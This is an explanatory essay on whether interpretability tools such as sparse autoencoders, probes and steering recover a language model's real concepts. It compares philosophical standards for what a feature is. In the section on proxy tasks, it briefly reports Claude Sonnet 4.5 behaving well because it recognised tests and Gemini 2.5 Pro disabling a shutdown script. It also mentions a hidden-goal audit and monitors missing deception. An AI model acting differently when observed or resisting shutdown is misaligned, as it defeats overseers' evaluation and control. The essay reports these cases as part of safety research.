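# Whether Refining Interpretability Tools on Useful Tasks Can Find a Model's Real Concepts

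## The question and the tools it concerns

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by studying the numbers inside it. Researchers today mainly study large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which take in text as short pieces called tokens and predict the next one. Training, not a programmer, determines the rules a model follows, by adjusting billions of numerical weights until the predictions are good. Any concepts the model relies on, such as a language, a profession or a false statement, are somewhere in the network, unlabelled.

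Researchers have built tools to find those concepts. To improve a tool, they score several versions on a task, keep the best one, change it and score again. They do not yet know whether this procedure finds the concepts the model uses or only produces tools that suit the tasks people happened to pick.

### Activations, directions and features

A language model computes a list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. Researchers call this list an activation. Later layers compute from the activations of earlier ones, so anything the model has computed about a text must be present in those activations to affect the output. An activation is also a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

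The usual hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. The standard example uses word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the general idea as a sum in *Toy Models of Superposition*. If two concepts are present in a text with strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$, and their directions are $W_1$ and $W_2$, the activation is $a_1W_1 + a_2W_2$, with another term for each additional concept present. The hypothesis concerns only how the network stores the answer to a question such as whether a text is sarcastic, and the computation that produces the answer may be very complicated.

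Researchers call such a concept a "feature", a term that is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and warned against settling on one too early. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that people use the word both for something inside the network, such as a direction, and for what it represents in the outside world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Here, a feature is a variable that the model itself represents and uses, whether or not any tool has found it. A model's ontology is the full set of its features, the concepts it uses to represent its inputs and compute its outputs.

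### Why single neurons rarely match single concepts

A neuron is one entry in the list at certain layers. Some neurons in image models stand for a single feature, responding to curves and little else, but this is rare in language models, where most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A forum post, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in the older model GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half the variation in a neuron's behaviour for only 5,203 neurons, under two per cent of the total.

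The leading explanation is superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to inspect completely and showed that this can happen. The network had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. It stored more of them when they were rare, in directions that were no longer all at right angles. This causes interference, since the presence of one feature now looks like the faint presence of its neighbours. But rare features seldom occur together, and a final step called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, removes much of the interference. A version of the network without that step never used superposition.

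A space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more nearly perpendicular directions than a two-dimensional space, so a real model could hold many more features than it has neurons, with each feature spread thinly over many neurons. To read the features, researchers then have to find the right directions without knowing how many there are.

### Sparse autoencoders

The tool that researchers have refined most heavily for this job is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a small second network that takes an activation $x$ from the model under study and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It does so in two steps:

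$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias, and applies an activation function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. The output is $z$, a long list in which each entry is one latent. The second line is the decoder, which holds one direction for each latent. It multiplies the direction of each active (nonzero) latent by that latent's value and adds the results to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximate copy of the original activation.

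Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give in its basic form as

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second adds up the sizes of the latents to penalize using many of them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Some newer designs drop the second term and instead fix how many latents may be active.

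The decoder is designed so that its sum has the same form as the sum in the direction hypothesis. If a model builds its activations by adding up a few rare features, a procedure that looks for short sums might recover them. Training doesn't specify what the SAE's latents should mean. Researchers work that out afterwards by looking at the texts on which a latent is active and naming it, or by having another language model name it.

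However, the loss doesn't measure whether latents match concepts. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely large dictionary with one active latent at a time could copy every activation perfectly, in effect by giving each its own entry, but would explain nothing. So a latent may match a feature of the model or may be a by-product of the search for sums with few terms.

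### Probes and steering

A probe is a much simpler tool, a basic classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects texts with known labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, and records the model's activations on them to train the classifier. High accuracy on new texts means that the activations contain information about the label. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this is evidence only of correlation. The model may not use what the probe detects, and a probe can find only concepts for which someone has collected labels.

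Probes can also test SAEs. In k-sparse probing, the classifier uses only the $k$ latents most relevant to the label. If it does well with $k=1$, a single latent correlates strongly with the concept, even though nobody trained the SAE to isolate that concept.

Steering means changing an activation while the model runs and observing the effect on the output. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public collection of SAEs and related tools, a model ordinarily replies that it has no personal preferences. When researchers activate a set of "pirate" latents, it says its favourite activity is plundering. This is causal evidence, which a probe cannot give, because the change in the activation produced the change in the text.

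### One turn of the refinement loop

In early 2025 a well-regarded SAE design was BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. Like other designs of the time, it had a known flaw called feature absorption, which got worse as dictionaries grew. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, illustrate it with a latent that is active on female names. A larger SAE may add a latent for the name "Lily" alone. The general latent then stops activating on "Lily", because training favors using one active latent over two, and now represents all female names except Lily. In a related flaw, feature splitting, the general latent disappears altogether. For example, separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace a single latent for punctuation marks.

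The Matryoshka design, named after the nested Russian dolls, changes the training objective. Bussmann and colleagues gave their SAE 65,536 latents and required the first 2,048 alone to reconstruct the activation, then the first 6,144, and so on through five nested dictionaries. The loss is the sum of all five errors. It penalises a general latent in the smallest dictionary for failing to activate on "Lily", because the specialised latent that would otherwise compensate is only in a larger dictionary.

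They then compared designs on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, using the labelled task of identifying a word's first letter. They used probes on the raw activations to find the directions that carried this information, then counted how often the latents matching a letter failed to activate on a word beginning with it and a more specialised latent activated instead. With about 40 latents active per token, this absorption rate was 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.05 for Matryoshka. BatchTopK spread each letter over three latents on average, while Matryoshka used one.

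BatchTopK did better on reconstruction, however, accounting for 72% of the variance in the activations compared with 70% for the newer Matryoshka design. Reconstruction at a given level of sparsity had guided most earlier SAE designs. Bussmann and colleagues regarded the two-point difference as an expected tradeoff and recommended Matryoshka for practical work. That seems sensible, but it rests on a judgement about which score should count.

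Later work built on the winning Matryoshka design. In December 2025 Google DeepMind released tools for every size of its Gemma 3 models and trained them with the Matryoshka technique, which it said helps SAEs find more useful concepts and fixes certain flaws in the previous release. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), published the same month, starts from the Matryoshka design and tries to fix a remaining problem, which is that the same valuable latents do not reliably reappear from one training run to the next. New variants were still appearing in mid-2026, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported early work on "turn-averaged" SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, describes the whole field as many small comparisons, each justified by scores, with later work building on whichever variant won.

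### No answer key

Researchers can check a tool against known features when they create the data themselves. Bussmann and colleagues also ran their two kinds of SAE on data generated from a small tree of known features, and saw directly that the Matryoshka version recovered the tree while a standard SAE showed absorption. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, and there would be little need for SAEs if one existed. Researchers therefore refine their tools using substitute measures: reconstruction error, sparsity, accuracy on labelled tasks, and another model's score for how well a latent can be explained. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that labelled tasks cover only a small part of what a language model encodes, because reliable labels don't exist for the rest.

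The labels are a further difficulty because they may not match the model's own concepts. In the first-letter task, "begins with L" is one concept to a person, but Chanin suggests that a model might have two, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. If so, an SAE with a latent for each would represent the model correctly but score worse on a test that rewards having a single latent per letter. Whether three latents for one letter are a defect therefore depends on how Gemma-2-2B represents letters, which is what the SAE is meant to discover. Chanin concludes that the loop produces real progress when the substitutes rank tools correctly, and otherwise wastes effort on changes that only look like improvements. In his own audit, he found two widely used scores unfit for this purpose.

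### A strong claim and a weak one

The refinement loop can be defended with a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that it produces tools that detect or change what people want them to, on problems like the ones used to select them. The strong claim is that successive tools approach the model's ontology, so that the latents of a good enough SAE, or the units of whatever replaces SAEs, would be the model's real concepts.

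Agreement among tools is not enough to establish the strong claim, because successive designs could settle on one stable result by all passing the same tests, and that result could still differ from what the model uses. The strong claim also assumes that there is one correct answer. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aspiration as carving networks "at their joints". Williams and colleagues doubt that a network must have a single natural way to divide it. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which is much closer to the weak claim. The choice matters in practice because Google DeepMind's interpretability team now measures its progress by feedback on proxy tasks, as it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

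The two claims hardly differ in practice while a tool is doing the job it was tested on. A latent that flags fraudulent emails with few mistakes is useful whatever it corresponds to inside the model. The difference matters on cases that no test covered. Suppose two SAEs each have a latent for female names, but one of the latents isn't active on "Lily". If the test set contains no Lilys, the two latents get the same score. That score alone gives no basis for predicting whether a latent will be active on "Lily". Someone with good reason to think that the latent matches the model's own variable can expect it to be, provided the model treats Lily as a female name.

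The same gap appears when researchers apply a tool design to another model. In one of their tests of how cleanly an SAE separates correlated concepts, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had an advantage on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M, a far smaller model. They suspect that the smaller model represents the relevant concepts less robustly.

Missing a female name such as Lily does little harm, but a safety monitor with the same kind of gap would miss a form of deception that no test-writer has imagined. Even a tool that had found the model's own variable for deception could fail there, because the model might handle the new case by some other means, but there would at least be a reason to expect the tool to work. A high score on known examples gives such a reason only if the new case resembles them. When a more capable model is in an unfamiliar situation, nobody can collect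 labelled examples in advance to check whether it does.

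## Deciding what would count as finding the model's concepts

Whether the refinement loop finds the model's real concepts depends on what a concept is, and researchers disagree about that. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call a feature: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a small subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). The paper attributes these different uses to genuine disagreement about the right level at which to analyse a network.

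Even if researchers agreed on where to look, they would still need a standard for deciding whether a tool had found the model's concepts. A concept could be whatever the tool measures, whatever the model's computation uses, whatever any good predictor of the same data must represent, or whatever helps people predict and control the model. The loop could succeed by one of these standards and fail by another.

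### Whatever the tool measures

The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman produced higher pressures than anyone had before. The known gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to keep devising new ways to measure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) connects this problem to his worry about concepts that nobody has a way to measure. Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations", a view that became known as operationalism.

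His main example was length. To measure a house, people lay a rod along it end to end and count. To measure a large piece of land, surveyors tape out one base line and calculate the rest from the angles between lines of sight, which assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for it. Nobody can check the distance to a star with a rod. Bridgman called the two kinds of length "tactual" and "optical" and held that, strictly, they are different concepts and need different names. People use one name for both because nobody has detected a difference between the results. He regarded the shared name as a convenience that people might one day have to give up if more accurate instruments revealed a difference.

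Operationalism makes the strong claim about the loop trivially true. By Bridgman's standard, an SAE whose latent for female names misses "Lily" and an SAE whose latent includes it define two different concepts, and each measures its own perfectly. Whichever tool the loop ends with has therefore found the concepts that the tool itself defines, as would a tool chosen at random.

Philosophers raised two standard objections to operationalism, and both apply here. Donald Gillies pointed out that if a method of measurement defines the concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the method is valid. Carl Hempel complained that there would be endlessly many concepts of length, temperature and everything else, when science aims at a simple and unified account. If the tool defined the model's concepts, every SAE design, dictionary size and random seed would define its own set, and a finding about one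 set would not apply to another. Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that equating meanings with operations went too far when taken out of context.

Hardly any observation could show that the loop had failed by this standard. The one candidate is that the same SAE training procedure can produce different latents from one run to the next, which arguably violates Bridgman's demand that the operations be unique.

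His warning about unfamiliar cases is more useful than his theory of meaning. If people define a concept by a method, the concept has no settled meaning in the kinds of cases where they haven't tried the method. For example, if "deception" means whatever a probe detects on a set of known examples, its meaning is still undefined for a new kind of example.

### What the computation uses

On a causal standard, a feature is a variable that the model's output depends on, so altering it should change the model's behaviour in a way that researchers can predict. A failed prediction would count against the tool that identified the feature. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. First, the pattern must carry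 information about the property, which a probe can test. Second, the model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at tasks that depend on the property. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent, so copying it from a text that has the property into a run on a text that lacks it should make the model more likely to mistake the second text for one that has it.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the idea exact with a small example. A network takes two pairs of shapes as input and must output "yes" if both pairs match or both mismatch, and "no" otherwise. One natural algorithm sets a variable $B_1$ to 1 if the first pair matches and 0 otherwise, sets $B_2$ the same way for the second pair, and outputs "yes" when $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal.

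Suppose that the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". If the network runs this algorithm, some part of its activations plays the role of $B_2$. Researchers can record the state of that part during another run, in which the second pair does match, and copy it into the present run. The answer should switch to "yes", although the shapes in front of the network haven't changed. The general requirement is

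$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm and $i$ is a change to the network. The map $\omega$ translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every change in an agreed set, changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and running the algorithm with it.

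Geiger and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers trained a network on this task but could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. The algorithm's structure appeared when the researchers rotated the space of a hidden layer, which amounts to choosing new axes for it. So the test must allow some freedom in how the network is described, but it is hard to decide how much.

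A second circuit shows why. It answers the shapes task correctly every time, but one part, $D_1$, records whether the first pair matches, while another, $D_2$, works out the final answer directly from all four shapes. The output copies $D_2$, so $D_1$ has no effect on it. No single part records whether the second pair matches, but comparing $D_1$ with $D_2$ reveals this, and a permissive enough translation makes the circuit an implementation of the original algorithm. Under that translation, "setting $B_1$ to 0" means rewriting two of the circuit's functions at once. Geiger and colleagues ask whether anyone would want to call this an implementation. That seems hard to justify, since deleting $D_1$ wouldn't change any answer. A probe would easily find $D_1$, even though the circuit doesn't use it to produce the answer.

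*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a more general limit. If researchers allow arbitrarily complicated translations, they can construct one, layer by layer, that fits an algorithm to a network. A causal claim therefore means little unless researchers specify which translations are allowed. Geiger and colleagues recommend judging such questions by how well an account generalises and predicts.

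*Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) warns that a model's activations are flexible enough that steering along a direction can control behaviour even when the model doesn't ordinarily use that direction to produce it. The paper therefore tests separately whether a compact state is enough to predict what follows, whether researchers can use it to control the model selectively, and whether effects in the unmodified model pass through it. By this reasoning, the "pirate" latents that changed a model's favourite activity to plundering show that the model can be controlled through them, but not that it relies on them when it writes about pirates unprompted.

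The loop fails by the causal standard if task scores rise from one tool to the next but predictions about interventions don't improve on inputs not used to fit the tool. It also fails if the interventions work only through pathways that are inactive in ordinary use. A mismatch with the concept that people expected is harder to judge. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) recovered high-level variables from a small network that tested numbers for divisibility, without an expert first proposing the algorithm. Average correlations with the recovered variables were 0.80 for one expected concept and 0.55 and 0.32 for two others. A low score might mean that the method missed the concept, or that the network was using something else, such as a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million.

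### What any good predictor has to track

Two people, or two networks, can make identical predictions about the world using quite different concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept used by one is guaranteed to translate into the other's terms. Their answer is a kind of variable they call a natural latent, which is unrelated to the latents of an SAE.

Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world that both parties observe, and let $\Lambda$ be a variable that neither observes directly. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once $\Lambda$ is known, neither part carries any further information about the other:

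$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The other is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the exact version of the condition, $\epsilon$ is zero.

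Suppose a parcel is either light or heavy, with equal probability, and a scale gives the right answer nine times in ten, with independent errors. Somebody weighs the parcel twenty times. Let $X_1$ be the first ten readings and $X_2$ the last ten. The parcel's weight satisfies mediation exactly, because once you know the weight, the first ten readings don't help you predict the last ten. It also very nearly satisfies redundancy, because either batch alone almost determines the weight. Uncertainty about the weight is one bit before any reading, about 0.47 bits after one reading, and about 0.003 bits after ten. The weight is therefore an approximate natural latent for the two batches.

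A clumsier variable, the weight together with the first reading, also satisfies mediation. But it fails redundancy, because nobody can recover the first reading from the second batch.

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any variable satisfying mediation determines any variable satisfying redundancy. Anything that both batches reveal is information they share, and the mediating variable must contain all the information they share. The theorem also holds approximately. If Alice's concept is the parcel's weight and Bob's is some other variable that satisfies mediation exactly, then Bob's variable determines the weight to within twice the redundancy error, or about 0.005 bits. If both concepts are natural latents, each determines the other.

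Their second theorem is that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob might have no concept of weight and just remember one batch of readings, either the first or the second, which trivially satisfies mediation. For Alice's concept to be a function of what Bob remembers in both cases, she has to be able to work it out from either batch alone, which is the redundancy condition.

These strong results rest on several assumptions. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, agree on how to divide the data into those two parts, and each have a concept that accounts for all the dependence between the two parts. A natural latent must also exist, and often none does. For example, two single readings from the scale are correlated, but neither is enough to determine the weight, and no other variable satisfies both conditions exactly.

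If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two halves of a document, the document's language easily satisfies redundancy, because either half is enough to identify it. It doesn't satisfy mediation, because the two halves of a French article usually share a topic and an author as well. A natural latent for the document would have to include all such shared properties, and each half alone would have to be enough to identify them all.

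Being able to work out a concept is also different from having it. Bob's remembered readings determine the parcel's weight, but he may never calculate it, and a network could likewise hold the information without ever turning it into a separate variable. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited internal bandwidth to represent natural latents, since these are the smallest mediating variables, but this is an intuition they have not proved. A natural latent is therefore a good guess about what a network represents, but a causal test would still have to confirm that the network uses it.

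Researchers could test the loop against this standard with data like the parcel readings, where they know the natural latent in advance. They would train two networks until both predicted the data equally well, then run the loop on each. The loop would have failed if nobody could calculate the weight from the units it settled on, or if the units in one network didn't translate into those in the other. The theorems don't apply to data with no natural latent, so a failure to translate there would show little.

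### What supports many predictions and interventions

A pragmatist holds that a concept is real to the degree that it supports successful predictions and interventions, and that several ways of dividing up a network may be good at once. Williams and colleagues argue for a similar view by comparison with biology. Someone studying a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while someone studying cells treats it as a mechanism with ion channels that open and close. Both descriptions can be true, and scientists choose between them according to what they want to explain.

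They think this changes how researchers should view feature splitting. Separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks are a defect only if the network has a single correct level of detail. Someone who wants to stop a model from using any punctuation would prefer one latent for all of it, while someone studying how the model recognises questions would want separate ones.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, describes six research orientations with different goals, assumptions and trade-offs. The pragmatic orientation centres on proxy tasks and safety interventions, while the ambitious one aims to understand a model's mechanisms completely. The survey also lists the relation between interpretation and truth, which it calls the ontology question, among the field's open problems.

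Under pragmatism, unlike operationalism, a tool can fail, because the uses that count include ones that played no part in choosing it. The loop fails by the pragmatist standard if scores rise on the tasks inside it while success at new predictions and interventions stays flat. If two quite different decompositions both keep succeeding, a pragmatist can accept both, but someone who believes in a single correct decomposition has to explain why both work.

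The pragmatist's standard is stricter the more uses it requires. If a concept only has to help with a few familiar tasks, the pragmatist is making the weak claim that the loop produces useful tools. If it has to support interventions on unfamiliar inputs across the whole range of the model's behaviour, the standard is nearly as demanding as the causal one. A pragmatist could easily shift between these standards after seeing the results, and so should name the required uses beforehand.

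### The argument that there is something to extract

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a much stricter view. They hold that a network that generalises well already contains explanations of its own behaviour, which are computations over its learned representations, and that interpretability research should extract them. They call the ideal version of such an explanation the network's ur-explanation.

This lets them distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. The two circuits for the shapes task produce identical answers, so an account of one is behaviourally faithful to the other, but their intermediate steps differ.

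Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue for believing in ur-explanations by adapting the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend the view that successful scientific theories are approximately true. Putnam argued that it would be a miracle for theories to make so many accurate new predictions if they were far from the truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this argument to networks, which make accurate predictions about data they have never seen. They argue that this would be miraculous if the networks' internal structure didn't correspond to anything in the world. They then apply it to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation predicts a network's activations at each layer, and the representations in the explanation pass causal tests, it would be miraculous if the explanation didn't approximately match what the network does.

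The second application seems to deserve more weight than the first, because it describes a test that an explanation could fail. But matching the activations isn't enough. A complete record of every calculation in the network matches them perfectly, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi set it aside as neither concise nor illuminating. A good explanation has to be much shorter than that record, and there may be more than one way to shorten it.

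Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument doesn't establish this. A network's success is a reason to think that it contains some structure that fits the world, but not that only one description of that structure is right. The circuit with $D_1$ and $D_2$ can be described in those terms or, under a permissive translation, in terms of $B_1$ and $B_2$, and both descriptions predict every answer. To prefer the first, we have to add a rule about which translations to allow, and that rule doesn't follow from the network's success. They also accept that the best explanation depends partly on its purpose. A rough explanation may be enough for steering a model, while a guarantee about its behaviour requires a more precise one.

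Even if a model had a unique explanation, people might not be able to understand it. They use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that matter to a model's computation but that people could not understand however well someone explained them. They conjecture, without arguing for it, that people can understand most of what matters in such models. Alien concepts would be a particular problem for the refinement loop because its labelled tasks use human categories, so a tool would get no credit for finding one.

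### Whether the definition has to come first

Since there are several standards, researchers could agree on a definition of a feature before refining any more tools. They can't tell whether a higher score is progress unless they know what the score is supposed to measure. Some alignment researchers want a stricter definition that would still hold under heavy optimisation, which they call a "True Name".

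An exact definition is not enough, however. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) observes that interpretability researchers' definitions of a feature generally lack a precise mathematical form, while the theory of deep learning has a definition with one. Theorists use the neural tangent kernel, a function that compares how a small change in the weights would affect the network's outputs on two inputs. They say a network learns features when this function changes during training. But this definition offers little help in interpreting what the network has learned.

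*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) expects theory and experiment to help each other. According to the paper, interpretability is still largely qualitative because functions related to meaning are hard to characterise mathematically. Theory could make the field's hidden assumptions precise and challenge them where necessary, and interpretability's findings would give theorists something to explain. Researchers would then have little reason to stop experimenting until they have a definition, and Elhage and colleagues had already warned against choosing one too early.

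But researchers can't do without a definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses an SAE is already committed to the theory that features are directions and that few of them are active at a time. This theory is built into the training objective, whether or not anyone has defended it. A loop that compares SAEs only with one another could run for years without exposing a mistake in the theory.

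Research on introspection in language models illustrates a middle course. According to Williams and colleagues, early studies measured only how accurate a model's reports about itself were. Philosophers objected that a model could infer accurate reports from general knowledge about systems like itself, without special access to its own states. Later experimenters therefore required a model to predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on its outputs. Researchers at Anthropic went on to alter models' internal states and test whether the models noticed. Lederman and Mahowald then argued that the results showed only that the models noticed a change, not that they knew what the change was.

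Nobody in that sequence had a final definition of introspection, but each new distinction ruled out an interpretation that the previous experiment had left open. Some psychologists came to use Bridgman's idea in a similar way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they stopped treating operational definitions as the full meaning of a concept and used them as provisional research tools. Before each round, a team running the refinement loop could likewise write down its current definition of a feature and the results that would make it reject the winning tool.

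## The argument that useful tools lead to the model's concepts

A tool that helps auditors discover a model's hidden goal has passed a harder test than a tool whose latents merely have plausible names. It is tempting to conclude that a tool with many such successes must have found concepts that the model really uses. The reasoning has five steps:

1. Researchers easily fool themselves about whether they understand a network.
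2. Tasks with objective results correct them from outside.
3. A tool that succeeds on many varied tasks would be an extraordinary coincidence unless it tracked real structure in the model.
4. When a task rewards the wrong thing, researchers can replace it.
5. So repeated refinement brings the tools closer and closer to the model's ontology.

The best-known advocates of task-driven research defend parts of this argument but stop well short of the last step.

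### Why researchers want tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, the team says it went about this badly. It had tracked the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity, and some new designs improved it. But nobody knew what a lower error meant when it was still above zero, or how low it had to be before an SAE could be used for a particular task. The team had hoped SAEs would give a readable version of any activation, and it says it learned little from six months of work about whether this was possible. It learned far more by using SAEs on specific tasks. They were good at revealing things nobody was looking for, but worse than simpler tools when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

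The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, a real goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Researchers usually can't measure progress towards such a goal directly, because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task that they can study today. The task is good enough if success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal.

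The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%.

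A proxy task can also test understanding more directly. In one experiment that the team praises, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged colleagues who didn't know the goal to find it. A proxy task can even be a single prediction, such as what effect an intervention will have. These tasks are close to the causal standard for a feature, because a wrong account of the model's internal variables should eventually lead to a wrong prediction.

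The first two steps of the argument therefore seem sound. But a task usually corrects a specific claim. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says that objective tasks help researchers find true insights, but that a true insight may still be useless. The North Star is meant to guard against useless insights. One insight might be that a certain direction affects whether Sonnet behaves as though it is being tested. Researchers could collect a hundred such insights without knowing what most of the model's concepts are.

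Researchers can also succeed at a task without learning anything about the model's internal variables. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This solved the problem, so they stopped without examining any of the model's activations.

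*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends, as a general policy, trying the simplest methods first and using complicated ones only when those fail. This is sensible for a safety team, but it means that a team refining its tools for usefulness will drop a concept-finding tool whenever a simpler method works, no matter how accurately the tool represents the model.

### What its defenders promise

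The DeepMind team doesn't promise that its approach will uncover a model's ontology. It says it has given up complete reverse-engineering as its own goal, though it can't rule out that others will succeed with more time and investment. It pictures a network as having some legible structure, which explains the main factors behind the model's behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. It attributes the field's successes to the legible structure and is comfortable with strategies that ignore the rest or put a limit on how much it matters. If this picture is right, a tool could be very useful while leaving out much of what the model computes with.

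Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, wants full understanding. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of his personal views, he compares less ambitious methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger can discover all at once that many of their assumptions were wrong. He also expects understanding to last longer, because people who know why a safety method works have a better idea of when it will stop working.

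Gao also wants researchers to improve their scores, but on measures of understanding itself. For one measure, researchers use written explanations of when each feature is active to simulate the activations. They then put the simulated values into the model in place of the real ones and check whether it still performs as well. Another measure, causal scrubbing, tests whether a proposed circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It replaces activity that the explanation implies is irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour survives. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest measures Gao can think of, so researchers must use weaker ones for now and move to stronger ones as their techniques improve. He expects researchers to find flaws in these measures too and to have to invent new ones, which he considers normal for a healthy field.

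Researchers have made progress of this kind. In 2022 they published a circuit for a simple language task that involved more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, with 64 channels in each. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does so in models that it trains from scratch to have few connections. This shows that some networks have simple circuits, but it is only indirect evidence that ordinary models do too. Gao guesses that his group could extend the method to existing models, but he also says that full understanding may turn out to be impossible.

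Gao's argument is nearly the reverse of the five-step argument. He thinks that understanding will produce useful tools, and he wants researchers to aim at understanding because pursuing immediate usefulness won't necessarily lead to it.

According to the DeepMind team, Jack Lindsey, who leads interpretability work at Anthropic, finds tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. His group prefers to take an interesting question or behaviour and try many things until it understands what is happening.

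This order makes success on a task better evidence that a finding is true, because the task played no part in producing the finding. But much of this advantage disappears if researchers choose the task after they have the finding, because they can choose one they expect it to pass. The DeepMind team allows this in its exploratory projects. It may be a reasonable way to decide whether to continue a project, but it is a weaker test than a task chosen beforehand.

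Anthropic's team has since moved closer to immediate applications as well. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding a network's mechanisms by breaking it into interpretable components, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. A complete account of the mechanisms has proved difficult, and it is proving easier to translate activations into ordinary language with tools such as those in Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

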